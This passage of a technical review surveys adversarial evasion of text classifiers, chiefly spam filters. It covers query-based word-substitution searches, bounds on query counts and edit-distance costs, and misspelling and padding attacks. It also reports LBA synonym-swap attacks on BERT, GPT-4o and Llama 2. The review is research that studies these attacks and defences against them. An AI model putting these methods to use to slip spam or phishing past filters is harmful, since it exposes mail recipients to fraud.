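| 1,000 common words | naive Bayes | 34 | 761 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | maximum entropy | 12 | 72 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | naive Bayes | 31 | 759 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random words | maximum entropy | 12 | 64 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

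No evasion cost more than 1.5 times the minimum, well within the guaranteed factor of 2. But disguising a typical message using the full dictionary took over 100,000 tests against either filter. Using the common words cut the number of tests by more than 90%, but it made the typical evasion 11 words longer for naive Bayes and only two words longer for maximum entropy. Maximum entropy had more words with large weights, so a few changes were enough to evade it.

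The table excludes the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the sender never found a word that changed the classification. At this stage the sender could only swap words in the body of the message, and features elsewhere, such as the headers, sometimes determined the classification. Lowd and Meek expect that a real sender could overcome this by editing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages.

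A spammer with many different messages can also use the same queries for all of them. In their study of "good word" attacks, Lowd and Meek looked for words that help any message past the filter. Adding "meeting" to the example message lowers its score from 4.0 to 2.5, but the filter still flags it, so the sender can't see that the word helped. The sender first finds a message that the filter only just flags, then adds dictionary words to it one at a time. Any word that gets this message through is a good word. About 30 words found with queries were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter.

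Without queries, the sender has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, as Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) also reports. Lowd and Meek had more success with words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam. In the best cases, it took 112 of these words to get a typical blocked message past the naive Bayes filter and 149 for maximum entropy, which made the message much longer. But the best source of words for one filter was the worst for the other, and a sender who can't test can't know which source to use.

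### Filters with curved boundaries

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to filters with curved boundaries. The extension applies when either the flagged texts or the passing texts form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. A linear filter has a flat boundary, so both of its sets are convex. A filter that passes everything within a certain distance of typical mail has a convex passing set.

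Mapping the whole boundary of such a filter can take exponentially many queries, but the sender only needs one lightly altered text that passes. *Near-Optimal Evasion* shows how to find one without mapping the boundary.

Suppose the flagged set is convex and the sender wants to minimise l1 cost. The points that cost at most $C$ form a diamond around the ideal message, with two corners for each feature. Each corner changes only one feature. If the filter flags every corner, it also flags everything between them because the flagged set is convex, so the minimum cost is above $C$. If any corner passes, the minimum is $C$ or less. The sender repeats this with new values of $C$ to narrow the range.

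With 23,000 features there are 46,000 corners. If the sender knows that the minimum lies between 1 and 16 and wants to get within 10% of it, five rounds are enough, which takes at most 230,000 queries. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* describes a refinement that needs on the order of $L + \sqrt{L}\,D$ queries, where $D$ is the number of features and $L$ the number of rounds. It also proves that any method needs at least $D$ queries and at least $L$ queries to guarantee success, so there is limited room for improvement.

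A convex passing set is harder to search, because the diamond may touch it in the middle of a face, where testing the corners won't reveal it. The sender instead takes random samples of passing texts, cuts the region through its middle, and discards the side that can't contain a passing text closer to the original. The number of queries grows roughly as $D^5$. Polynomial growth counts as efficient in theory, but 500 features would require about 30 trillion queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

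*Query Strategies* also considers the other norms. The table shows when a sender can get as close to the minimum as they want with polynomially many queries.

| Cost | Flagged set convex | Passing set convex |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ below 1 | yes, by testing the corners | generally hard, because the cost is not convex |
| $p = 1$ | yes, by testing the corners | yes, by random sampling |
| $p$ above 1 | no | yes, by random sampling |

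The difference comes from the shape of the set of points that cost at most $C$. When $p$ is below 1, the set has the same corners as the diamond but curves inward between them, so the same tests cover it. When $p$ is above 1, the set bulges outward. Under l2 with two features, it is a circle, and the largest circle that fits inside the diamond has only 0.71 times the radius of that circle. With 500 features the ratio is 0.045, so testing the corners can only guarantee a cost within a factor of about 22 of the minimum.

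More queries can fill in the space between the corners, but the number needed to surround a round shape grows exponentially with the number of features. To guarantee an l2 cost within a factor of $1 + \epsilon$ of the minimum, any method needs at least

$$\left(\frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2 - 1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries in the worst case. For a factor of 2, this is about 1.3 million queries with 100 features and about $10^{31}$ with 500. For other values of $p$ above 1, *Query Strategies* proves exponential growth only for close approximations, and leaves it unclear how hard looser ones are.

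These lower bounds apply to the hardest filter to evade among those with a convex flagged set. A linear filter is much easier to evade under l2, since the sender can measure its weights and calculate the smallest change that evades it. The bounds also assume that the sender can query any point, including fractions of a word. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues knew of only one result outside the convex family when they wrote *Classifier Evasion*, a paper on open problems from the same period. That result was Lowd and Meek's factor of 2 for linear filters with whole words.

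The l1 cost is therefore the easiest of these costs to search, because it has few corners and each involves a single feature. Theorists have good reason to prefer it for that, but ease of search is not evidence that l1 measures what a sender loses.

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) studied how many queries an adversary needs to match the best attack by someone who knows the classifier completely. Their lower bound on this number depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries, which is roughly how uncertain an outsider is about where the boundaries lie. The bound gave meaningful security guarantees for two classical learning algorithms, though only on two synthetic tasks.

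### Query budgets for neural classifiers

Recent attacks on neural text classifiers use far fewer queries, but with no guarantee that the alteration is close to the smallest that would work. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack limited to between 50 and 1,000 queries per text. The attacker sees only the classifier's verdict, as a spammer would. The attack first replaces random words with synonyms until the verdict changes. It then tries other synonyms at the same positions, favoring those that have changed the verdict most often, and restores original words where it can.

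They based the budgets on TextFooler, an earlier attack that also has access to the classifier's confidence in each prediction. The table gives results for 500 texts from each collection, with BERT, a widely used neural language model, as the classifier.

| Texts | Average length (words) | TextFooler's average queries | Smallest budget | Success and words changed | Largest budget | Success and words changed |
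|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 110 | 50 | 90.7%, 14.0% | 150 | 94.6%, 12.1% |
| News | 43 | 255 | 100 | 78.0%, 14.3% | 300 | 87.7%, 12.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 406 | 200 | 97.1%, 8.2% | 600 | 99.6%, 6.6% |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 733 | 400 | 87.3%, 4.2% | 1,000 | 93.3%, 3.7% |

Changing 14.0% of a 20-word review means changing about three words. Increasing the number of queries from 50 to 150 lowers this by less than half a word on average, so most of the benefit comes from the first 50. The search method makes a large difference when queries are scarce. HQA-Attack, an earlier method that also uses only the classifier's verdicts, changed 25.2% of the words in these reviews with 50 queries and 14.4% with 150.

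These numbers are much lower than the 261,000 queries for Hotmail partly because the attacks solve different problems. Lowd and Meek's sender searched a dictionary of 23,000 words for the best ones to add, while this attack searches only synonyms for words already in the text. A film review also has no link or product name that the attacker must keep, and changing how a classifier labels a review may be easier than getting an advertisement past a spam filter.

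Guo and colleagues also used the smallest budgets to attack large language models. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 71.7% of the short film reviews, changing 19.8% of the words, and on 50.7% of the Yelp reviews, changing 22.3%. It succeeded more often against Llama 2, on 89.6% of the film reviews and 63.1% of the Yelp reviews. Both models are old, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

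### How much querying a real filter permits

A webmail provider can't easily stop a spammer from opening an account and sending messages to it. But Nelson and colleagues point out that more queries take more resources and attract more suspicion. Spammers can spread their tests over several accounts or send them slowly, and both add to the work. The most direct search starts from the ideal message and tests small variations on it, but *Query Strategies* notes that these queries make the attacker's intentions much easier to infer.

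By this standard, 261,000 tests for one message look impractical unless a very large mailing depends on that message, and even a few hundred may attract attention. Guo and colleagues cite the price of queries and the risk of exposure as reasons to keep query budgets small, but the budgets they chose reflect how many queries TextFooler needed, not any provider's actual limit.

The kind of feedback matters as much as the number of tests. Nelson and colleagues observe that if a linear filter reveals its score, the sender can work out every weight with one more query than there are features, or ten queries for the nine words in the example. A provider that only sorts messages into the inbox or the junk folder reveals much less. A sender with access to similar mail can also train a copy of the filter and do most of the searching offline, without querying the provider's filter. Nelson and colleagues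 leave open how many queries this would save.

Most of the theory also assumes that the filter does not change during the search, but providers retrain their filters. In preliminary tests, Lowd and Meek found frequent retraining effective against good word attacks. A sender who spreads 100,000 queries over several months to avoid attention may end up with a precise description of an outdated filter.

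## Edit distance, and whether l1 measures it

The searches described so far measure cost on the word vector, but a sender edits a text, and edit distance counts changes to the text itself. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* gives edit distance on email messages as its first example of a cost that a spammer might want to keep low, but every cost it then analyses is a norm on feature vectors. It connects the two only by remarking, as mentioned earlier, that the l1 norm is "a natural measure of edit distance for email spam", and it gives no argument for this.

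It is easy to prove that if two messages are far apart in l1, turning one into the other takes many edits. But messages that are close together in l1 can also be many edits apart, although this matters less than one might expect for the simplest filters.

### Computing edit distance

Levenshtein distance, the standard form of edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Turning "pills" into "pi11s" takes two substitutions. With longer strings it is harder to be sure that no shorter sequence of edits exists, so a computer uses dynamic programming, as in the camouflage problem, to build up the answer from the distances between the beginnings of the two strings.

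Let $d_{i,j}$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of string $A$ and the first $j$ characters of string $B$. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki give the recurrence, starting from $d_{i,0} = i$ and $d_{0,j} = j$:

$$d_{i,j} = \min\big(d_{i-1,j-1} + \delta(A_i, B_j),\;\; d_{i-1,j} + 1,\;\; d_{i,j-1} + 1\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 0 if the two characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The first option pairs the last two characters, the second deletes the last character of $A$, and the third inserts the last character of $B$. For "pills" (down the side) and "pi11s" (along the top), the recurrence produces this table:

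| | (nothing) | p | i | 1 | 1 | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| p | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| i | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| l | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| l | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| s | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The edit distance is the 2 in the bottom right corner. It comes from the 2 diagonally above it, which is the distance between "pill" and "pi11", because the final letters match and need no edit.

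The edit distance from "pills" to "tablets" is 5. The sender can replace "pil" with "tab", keep the second "l", insert "et" and keep the "s". Four edits can't be enough, because at most two of the seven letters in "tablets" can be kept from "pills", and each of the other five needs an edit. A buyer would understand either replacement, and "tablets" looks much more respectable, but it is more than twice as far from "pills" as the other. "Bills" is only one edit from "pills", but it wouldn't tell a buyer what is for sale.

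### Different operations and different units

Levenshtein distance counts every operation as one by convention, but the Helsinki notes list several variants. Hamming distance allows only substitutions. Damerau–Levenshtein distance adds an operation that swaps two neighbouring characters, so "plils" is one edit from "pills" instead of two. Weighted edit distance gives each operation its own weight. If replacing "l" with the look-alike "1" had a weight of 0.2, "pi11s" would be only 0.4 from "pills".

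Another variant adds less to the distance for inserting or deleting a block of text than for inserting or deleting its characters one by one. This would suit the case of a sender who pads messages, because pasting in 1,000 characters of a news article takes one action, but plain Levenshtein distance counts 1,000 insertions. In *The threshold q-gram distance*, a paper on comparing DNA sequences, Franco, Cenzato and colleagues (2025) mention swaps and large copy-and-paste edits as cases that ordinary edit distance handles badly.

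If every edit counts equally, the edit distance between two texts is the same in both directions. This symmetry poorly describes what a sender loses, because deleting "pills" from an advertisement ruins it, while putting the word back repairs it. A weighted distance can reflect this difference by giving the deletion more weight than the insertion.

Edit distance also depends on whether it counts characters or words. Replacing "pills" with "tablets" takes five character edits but one word edit. Adding a space to make "pil ls" takes one character edit but two word edits, since one word has become two. A word count doesn't show how badly the sender has misspelled a word, and a character count is higher when a synonym is long.

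Language models split text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Suppose a model has a token for "pills" but splits "pi11s" into "pi", "11" and "s". Changing "pills" to "pi11s" then takes three token edits: one substitution and two insertions. Another model might split "pi11s" differently, so the distance would depend on which model the filter uses. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, avoid this by measuring edits with a tokenizer that belongs to the adversary, not the classifier. In their experiments, this tokenizer splits the text at spaces.

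### Why a large l1 distance means many edits

Let $N_w(s)$ be the number of times word $w$ occurs in text $s$, counting every word, whether or not the filter has it in its vocabulary. If $d_{\text{word}}$ is the edit distance in words, then

$$\sum_w |N_w(s') - N_w(s)| \;\le\; 2\,d_{\text{word}}(s, s').$$

The proof looks at one edit at a time.

- Inserting or deleting a word changes one count by one.
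- Substituting a word lowers one count by one and raises another by one, for a total change of two.
- A sequence of $k$ edits therefore changes the counts by at most $2k$ in total. Later edits may undo the effect of earlier ones, but this only makes the sum smaller.

One word edit can change a message's word counts by at most two in l1 distance, so if the counts of two messages differ by 40, the sender needs at least 20 word edits. The bound is exact when every edit replaces one word with another that the message doesn't otherwise contain. Similarly, one character edit can change the counts by at most three, as when an added space turns "pills" into "pil" and "ls".

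If "example.com" has a weight of 10 because it is the payload, deleting it adds 10 to the weighted l1 distance but is still a single word edit. The inequality then holds with twice the largest weight in place of 2, which may be too loose to be useful. It would be fairer to compare this distance with a weighted edit distance that also counts the deletion as 10.

The bound for word counts is the simplest case of a result from string matching. A q-gram is a run of $q$ consecutive characters, so the 2-grams of "pills" are "pi", "il", "ll" and "ls". Ukkonen (1991), in *Approximate String Matching with q-grams and Maximal Matches*, used the difference between two strings' q-gram counts as a lower bound on their edit distance. As Franco and colleagues state the result, with $N_g(s)$ for the number of times q-gram $g$ occurs in $s$,

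$$\sum_g |N_g(s') - N_g(s)| \;\le\; 2q\,d_{\text{char}}(s, s').$$

Each character belongs to at most $q$ of these overlapping runs, so substituting it removes at most $q$ runs and creates at most $q$ new ones. With $q = 1$ and words in place of characters, this gives the inequality for word counts.

In the running example, suppose the sender writes "buy ch3ap pi11s now at example.com". The "3" changes the pairs "he" and "ea" to "h3" and "3a". The two 1s change "il", "ll" and "ls" to "i1", "11" and "1s". The 2-gram counts therefore differ by 10. By the bound, each edit can account for at most 4 of that difference, so at least 10/4 = 2.5 edits are necessary, which rounds up to the three the sender made.

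Ukkonen wanted a faster way to compare strings. Comparing q-gram counts takes time proportional to the length of the strings, while filling in the table for edit distance takes time proportional to the product of their lengths. For two emails of 2,000 characters, the table has about four million cells. A search program can therefore use q-grams to discard strings that are certainly too far apart, and calculate edit distance only for the rest. It still has to check the rest because two strings can have similar q-gram counts without being close.

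### Why a small l1 distance can hide many edits

The most obvious failure of l1 distance is that it ignores word order. "Example.com at now pills cheap buy" contains exactly the words of the ideal message, so its l1 distance from that message is zero. Yet producing it takes six word edits, as many as replacing every word, and no buyer would understand it.

Counting longer runs narrows this gap without closing it. Counts of word pairs would differ between the original message and its reversal, because the two share no ordered pairs of neighbouring words. But different strings can have identical counts. Franco and colleagues give the example of ACACGACACG and ACGACACACG, which contain the same 3-grams the same number of times in a different order.

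How much this matters depends on the filter. The example's filter ignores word order, so the reversed message still scores 4.0, and a sender who only wants to get past such a filter never needs to reorder words. Suppose the sender can pass by removing $D$ words and adding $I$, an l1 distance of $D + I$. The easiest way to make these changes is to replace removed words with added ones until either runs out, then delete or insert the rest. The number of word edits is the larger of $D$ and $I$, which is between half the l1 distance and all of it.

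If a filter counts every word and ignores order, the minimal adversarial cost in word edits is at least half the minimal cost in l1 and at most equal to it. This is probably the best argument for calling l1 a natural measure of edit distance, and it is a reasonable one, because a factor of two is no worse than the guarantee that Lowd and Meek proved for their search over whole words.

The factor can still change which evasion appears to have the lowest cost. With unit costs, the minimum l1 cost in the example was 2. The minimum number of word edits is 1, because the sender can replace "pills" with "thanks" and bring the score to exactly zero. Deleting "pills" and "cheap" has the same l1 cost as this replacement but takes two edits.

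The argument fails if the filter records only whether each word is present. If an advertisement mentions "pills" four times, removing the word changes one entry from 1 to 0, an l1 distance of 1, but the sender has to make four deletions. If the word appeared 40 times, the l1 distance would still be 1. The error is less serious for additions. Adding "meeting" five times takes five word edits and also gives an l1 distance of 1, but a sender facing this filter would add it only once.

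Franco and colleagues study a compromise that records exact counts up to a limit and treats everything above it as "many". Capping the counts never increases the difference between two texts, so the upper bound of $2q$ per edit still holds. But strings of different lengths can now have the same profile. If every count of 2 or more is recorded as 2, ACACGACACG has the same 3-gram profile as ACACGACACACG, which is two characters longer.

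The filter's vocabulary is another source of error. Most filters drop rare words, and some, like the one Zhang and colleagues tested, drop nearly all words. An l1 distance calculated from such a filter's features omits changes to words outside the filter's vocabulary, so a sender could add a paragraph of invented words without increasing it. The distance also undercounts misspellings, because it includes the removal of "pills" but not the addition of "pi11s".

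### Four evasions and four distances

The misspelled message, "buy ch3ap pi11s now at example.com", passes the example's filter. The filter has no weight for either misspelling, so the message loses the 4.5 points for "cheap" and "pills" and scores −0.5. The table compares it with three other messages that pass.

| Altered message | Score | l1, filter's vocabulary | l1, all words | Word edits | Character edits |
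|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy ch3ap pi11s now at example.com | −0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| buy now at example.com | −0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| buy cheap thanks now at example.com | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| buy cheap pills now at example.com meeting attached thanks | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 24 |

The misspelled message is the farthest of the four from the original if l1 counts all words, but it needs the fewest character edits. If l1 counts only words in the filter's vocabulary, the misspelled message is at the same distance as the two messages that no longer mention pills. The version that replaces the product with "thanks" needs the fewest word edits, but it is about the worst advertisement of the four. A limit of two edits allows the misspelled message if it counts words, but not if it counts characters.

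The padded message keeps the whole offer, but three of the four measures rank it last. By character edits, it is eight times as far from the original as the misspelled message. If the recipient reads only the first line, the sender loses almost nothing from this extra distance. The two messages that keep the offer are at opposite ends of the character-edit ranking, so even the measure closest to what the sender types does not reliably favour the messages the sender would want to send.

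### Adding characters to evade a compression filter

Some filters read text as a sequence, and for these the sender has to think about position as well as choice of words. Burago and Lowd, in *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers* (2015), studied one such type. It rests on the idea that a message compresses well alongside similar messages. The filter learns two models, one from spam and one from legitimate mail, each of which predicts the next character from the few before it. It then flags a message that the spam model predicts better. Its score is

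$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\,\log\frac{P(x \mid \text{spam})}{P(x \mid \text{legit})},$$

where $|x|$ is the length in characters, and the threshold is usually zero. Earlier researchers had proposed these filters partly because they seemed harder to evade than linear ones. The same word may help more or less depending on what stands next to it.

Burago and Lowd allowed their simulated sender only to append characters to the end of a spam message. A generator added the characters one at a time, choosing each at random with probabilities that depended on the preceding characters. It stopped as soon as the filter let the message through, or when the added text reached 20 times the length of the original message. Burago and Lowd assumed that the sender had a sample of spam and legitimate mail like the one used to train the filter.

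The generator needs probabilities that favour characters typical of legitimate mail. The baseline method copies them from the filter's own model of legitimate mail. The best of the three methods that Burago and Lowd devised appends sample messages to known spam and separates the combinations that pass the filter from those it still flags. Then, for each context of a few characters, it favours next characters that are more common in the combinations that pass and never uses those that are more common in the flagged ones.

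They tested this on 6,046 email bodies from the SpamAssassin collection, using 3,627 to train the filter and 2,419 to check it. With a memory of three characters, the filter misclassified about 2% of the test messages. To measure how much an evasion lengthened a message, they divided the altered message's length by the original's and averaged this ratio over 1,000 random additions for each spam message. The table gives the result as the percentage of the original length that the sender had to add.

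| Source of the added text | Filter's memory (characters) | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised generator | 3 | 8% | 11% | 33% | 163% |
| Optimised generator | 10 | 7% | 7% | 13% | 84% |
| Imitation of legitimate mail | 3 | 70% | 99% | 314% | 750% |
| Imitation of legitimate mail | 10 | 89% | 96% | 168% | 519% |

The optimised generator never failed. The headline result, that some messages need only 11% more characters, is the mean for the shorter memory. The paper's introduction gives 11% as the median, but the detailed results put the median at 8%. Burago's (2014) master's thesis, which has the same title, reported a median of 18% and a mean of 23% for an earlier version of the experiment.

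In runs that used only 1% of the messages, the three methods needed median additions of 49% to 58%, compared with 106% for the baseline. The 11% figure therefore applies to a sender who has a large sample of the right kind of mail.

Even the lower numbers are averages over many random endings, not minimums, and none of the methods directly minimises the length of the addition. A sender who generated 1,000 endings for one message could send the shortest. Burago and Lowd preferred a random generator because a filter could quickly learn to recognise a fixed ending.

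Here the length ratio measures edit distance. Turning a message into a version that is $m$ characters longer takes at least $m$ edits, and appending takes exactly $m$. The l1 cost of appending is also $m$ if the features are 4-gram counts. A filter with a memory of three characters adds up one term for each run of four characters in the message, so at a threshold of zero it behaves like a linear filter on these counts. Appending $m$ characters adds $m$ 4-grams and removes none, so the l1 distance between the counts is $m$, which is within Ukkonen's limit of $8m$.

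$m$ does not measure how an edit affects the recipient. In one of the runs on a small sample, an advertisement for copying DVDs passed after the generator added "It spamassin-dev". Another message needed the beginning of what looks like a quoted reply to a mailing list. These fragments are gibberish, but each appears below a complete sales pitch. Substituting the same number of characters inside the pitch could have made it unreadable, at the same edit distance.

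### Misspelling words within an edit budget

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* describes DeepWordBug, an early attack that used edit distance to keep altered texts readable. It ranks the words in a text by their effect on the classifier's output, which it can measure by replacing each word with an unknown one. It then misspells the most influential words. Substituting, deleting or inserting a random letter adds one to the edit distance, and swapping two neighbouring letters adds two. The published procedure continues until it reaches a maximum edit distance, even if an earlier version already fools the classifier, so that maximum isn't a measure of the smallest distance that would work.

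The attack exploits a weakness of classifiers with a fixed dictionary, which treat every misspelling as the same "unknown" word. Changing one letter therefore has as much effect as replacing the whole word, and the kind of misspelling hardly matters. Swaps did worse in the tests only because each counted as two edits, so the attack could make half as many. Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts a swap as one edit, so using it would have removed that handicap without changing any of the altered texts.

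With a budget of 30, the attack reduced the accuracy of a word-based neural network on the Enron collection of spam and legitimate mail from 96.4% to 25.8%. The emails averaged 190 words, so the attack misspelled about 16% of the words. Misspelling random words reduced accuracy only to 67.8%. The accuracy of a network that read individual characters fell less, from 95.6% to 75.4% with the most effective of the attack's own ranking methods.

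These results overstate how much the attack helps a spammer. About 70% of the unknown words in the Enron collection occur in spam, so the classifier tends to treat an unknown word as a sign of spam. The paper concludes that the attack works better at making legitimate mail look like spam. In the running example, misspelling helps because unknown words have no weight. If each had a weight of 2.0, "buy ch3ap pi11s now at example.com" would score 3.5 and the filter would flag it.

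The paper cites psychological research in which people could still read text with jumbled letters, only about 11% more slowly, but it doesn't claim that a small edit distance guarantees a coherent sentence. On a news classification task, the attack cut accuracy from 88% to between 12% and 15%. An automatic spelling corrector raised accuracy to between 62% and 82% when each chosen word had one error, but only to 34% when each had lost two letters. A count of changed words would be the same for both attacks.

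Misspellings affect later classifiers differently. RoBERTa, the language model that Huang and colleagues use, splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces in its vocabulary instead of replacing each with a single "unknown" entry. A misspelling still changes the model's input, but the result depends on which letters change and how the word is split, so an attacker can no longer assume that any error will turn the word into an "unknown".

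Later work also covers more kinds of edits. Huang and colleagues point out that guarantees against a fixed number of word substitutions no longer apply once an attacker inserts a single word, and they offer guarantees that cover insertions, deletions and substitutions together. In one of their examples, an attack called Clare got a real spam message past an unprotected classifier by inserting two words. Because they count whole words, badly misspelling two words would also have counted as two edits.

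## Substitutions that cost the sender little

Replacing "money" with "cash" in an advertisement changes two entries in the word vector, so with unit weights the l1 cost is 2. Deleting two words from the offer has the same l1 cost, but substituting "cash" leaves the offer complete.

Li and Vorobeychik object to the l1 cost on these grounds. Their other example is "claerance" for "clearance", a misspelling that barely slows a reader but also has an l1 cost of 2. They call the tactic feature cross-substitution, because the sender replaces one feature with another that serves essentially the same purpose. It also works outside email. On a Unix computer, "cp file1 file2" and "cat file1 > file2" both copy a file, so a detector that has learned to look for only one of these commands in malicious scripts is easy to evade with the other.

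### A cost that forgives equivalent words

Li and Vorobeychik give each word $i$ an equivalence class $F_i$, which contains the word itself and everything the sender could use in its place. For a filter that records only whether a word is present, the cost becomes

$$c(x', x) = \sum_i \; \min_{j \in F_i,\; x'_j \neq x_j} a_i\,|x'_j - x_i|.$$

For each word $i$, the formula compares the word's original value with the new values of the members of its class that have changed. If the ideal message contained word $i$ and an equivalent has been added, both values are 1 and the term is zero.

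Suppose "pills" and "tablets" form a class, the ideal message contains only "pills", and all weights are one.

| Change | Term for "pills" | Term for "tablets" | Equivalence-based cost | l1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete "pills" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| replace "pills" with "tablets" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| keep "pills" and add "tablets" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| leave both words as they were | 0, by convention | 0, by convention | 0 | 0 |

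In the first row, only "pills" has changed, from 1 to 0, so its term is 1. In the second row, the term for "pills" can use the new value of "tablets" instead. That value is 1, the same as the old value of "pills", so the cost is 0.

In the last row, no member of the class has changed, so the formula takes the minimum of an empty set. Mathematicians usually define that minimum as infinity, which would give even the unaltered message an infinite cost. The formula only makes sense if the minimum is defined as zero. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, state that the cost reduces to l1 when every word is alone in its class, and this is true only under the same convention.

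The sum must also include words outside the filter's vocabulary. Otherwise, replacing "pills" with "pi11s" would count as a deletion and cost 1. If the sum includes these words and each misspelling is in the same class as the word it replaces, "buy ch3ap pi11s now at example.com" costs nothing. This message passes the example's filter, so the minimal adversarial cost falls from 2 under l1 to zero.

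The formula gives an odd result if the ideal message contains both "pills" and "tablets". Deleting "pills" costs 2, even though "tablets" still names the product, because the terms for both words compare the word's original value of 1 with the new value of 0 for "pills". Under l1 the same deletion costs 1.

Free swaps also make the mathematics harder. Lowd and Meek's guarantee for their search assumes that all changes cost the same, so it no longer applies. One of the 2018 paper's two models of the sender excludes free swaps altogether, because it requires every altered message to cost something.

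### What belongs in a class

The formula's accuracy depends on how words are grouped into classes. For most of their experiments, Li and Vorobeychik put two words in the same class if replacing at most two letters turns one into the other. This rule groups "claerance" with "clearance", but it also groups "cheat" with "cheap", "bills" with "pills" and "not" with "now". Under the formula, a sender could therefore write "buy cheat bills not at example.com" at no cost.

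One-for-one classes also miss longer substitutes. American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* lists ways to advertise Viagra without naming it, including "impotence meds" and "the little blue pill". Readers would understand either phrase, but the formula treats most of the words in each as additions.

Another difficulty is that misspelling every word in a message has the same zero cost as misspelling one, although readers would probably trust the fully misspelled message much less. A reviewer of the 2014 paper asked whether there was a point at which nobody would believe the message and no spammer would bother to send it. In their published reply, Li and Vorobeychik said that the definition of the classes should account for this, and that it was also why they included a cost budget. But a budget can't limit swaps that have zero cost. Assigning a small cost to each swap would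 limit them, but someone would have to decide how large it should be, and Li and Vorobeychik acknowledged that how the response rate depends on an email's content was still an open question.

### How far the estimated cost falls

Li and Vorobeychik compared the two cost functions by simulating a sender who uses an extension of Lowd and Meek's search to replace letters in spam from the Enron collection. The equivalence-based cost was significantly lower than the l1 cost, and the difference, which they chart but don't quantify, grew with the size of the classes. They conclude that many more senders could evade the filter within their budgets than a defender relying on the l1 cost would expect.

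Part of the drop follows from the definition, since each swap goes from 2 units to none. The increase in spam getting through, which is what matters to a defender, was smaller. A reviewer pointed out that, for the same budget, the filters did not do much worse under the new cost than under l1. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the impact is smaller when classes are limited to one or two letters, and that it tends to be largest with a budget of 5. A sender with a much smaller budget can't evade the filter under either cost, while a large budget is enough under both.

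Larger classes had a greater impact, and additional experiments allowed three or four replaced letters. But with four replacements, the class of "pills" includes "boats". So l1 overstates the cost most when the classes contain the most words that would ruin the message.

### Why a smaller vocabulary is easier to evade

Engineers often limit a filter to the most informative words. This makes the filter faster and reduces overfitting, in which a filter learns accidental features of its training data. Li and Vorobeychik argue that this limit also helps the sender, who can replace words the filter checks with words it ignores.

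The example's filter has weights for "cheap" and "pills" but not for "inexpensive" or "tablets", so the sender can write "buy inexpensive tablets now at example.com", which scores −0.5 and passes. If the filter also had weights of 1.5 for "inexpensive" and 3.0 for "tablets", the new message would score 4.0, the same as the old one, and the sender would have to find other substitutes. A filter can learn a weight for a word only if the word appears in its training mail, so a larger vocabulary does little against a newly invented misspelling.

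To test the argument, Li and Vorobeychik ranked words by how much their frequency differed between spam and legitimate mail, and trained filters on the top-ranked ones. On the Enron collection, they used between 5 and 1,000 words from a pool of 3,000. They tested naive Bayes, two kinds of support vector machine and a neural network, with and without a simulated sender trying to evade the filters. They repeated the tests on Ling-Spam and a collection of internet advertisements.

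When no sender tried to evade the filter, its error usually stopped falling after a certain number of words. Li and Vorobeychik report that this number tended to be higher when a sender did try, under both the l1 and the equivalence-based cost. When a large share of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the filter's errors. Substitution could increase the errors further, particularly with larger classes.

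One reviewer thought the explanation was obvious, since a filter with fewer words is more likely to have dropped an equivalent of a word it kept. Another doubted the finding and saw no shift in most of the charts. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the ordinary error often stays flat over a wide range of vocabulary sizes, and that in such cases they chose the smallest vocabulary that reached the minimum error. They did not claim that the shift always occurs.

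Their reply makes the conflict less severe. If the ordinary error is the same with 200 words as with 800, the filter's owner can use 800 and lose no accuracy. The finding is then a warning against discarding words just because they don't improve accuracy on past mail. The 2014 paper also proposes two defences that account for substitution. One trains the filter on whole equivalence classes, and the other trains it on the sender's expected response.

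### Paying people to evade a filter

All of this relies on simulated senders. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, had people do the task instead. They recruited 265 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. The participants completed 482 tasks, at most two each.

Each participant passed a short English test and could read a tutorial. In each task, the participant saw one of ten spam or phishing emails, which served as the ideal message, and typed an altered version beside it. After each submission, the participant learned whether it had passed the filter and, if it had, its score. Participants could make up to 20 submissions, the first five for practice. They were not told how the filter or the score worked.

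The filter was a naive Bayes classifier with a vocabulary of 500 words and an accuracy of about 91%. In the noisy condition, it reversed its verdict at random 10% of the time. The cost was either plain l1 or the equivalence-based cost, with classes made up of WordNet synonyms and words that differ by one or two characters. A submission with cost $c$ that passed the filter scored

$$100\,e^{-1.5c},$$

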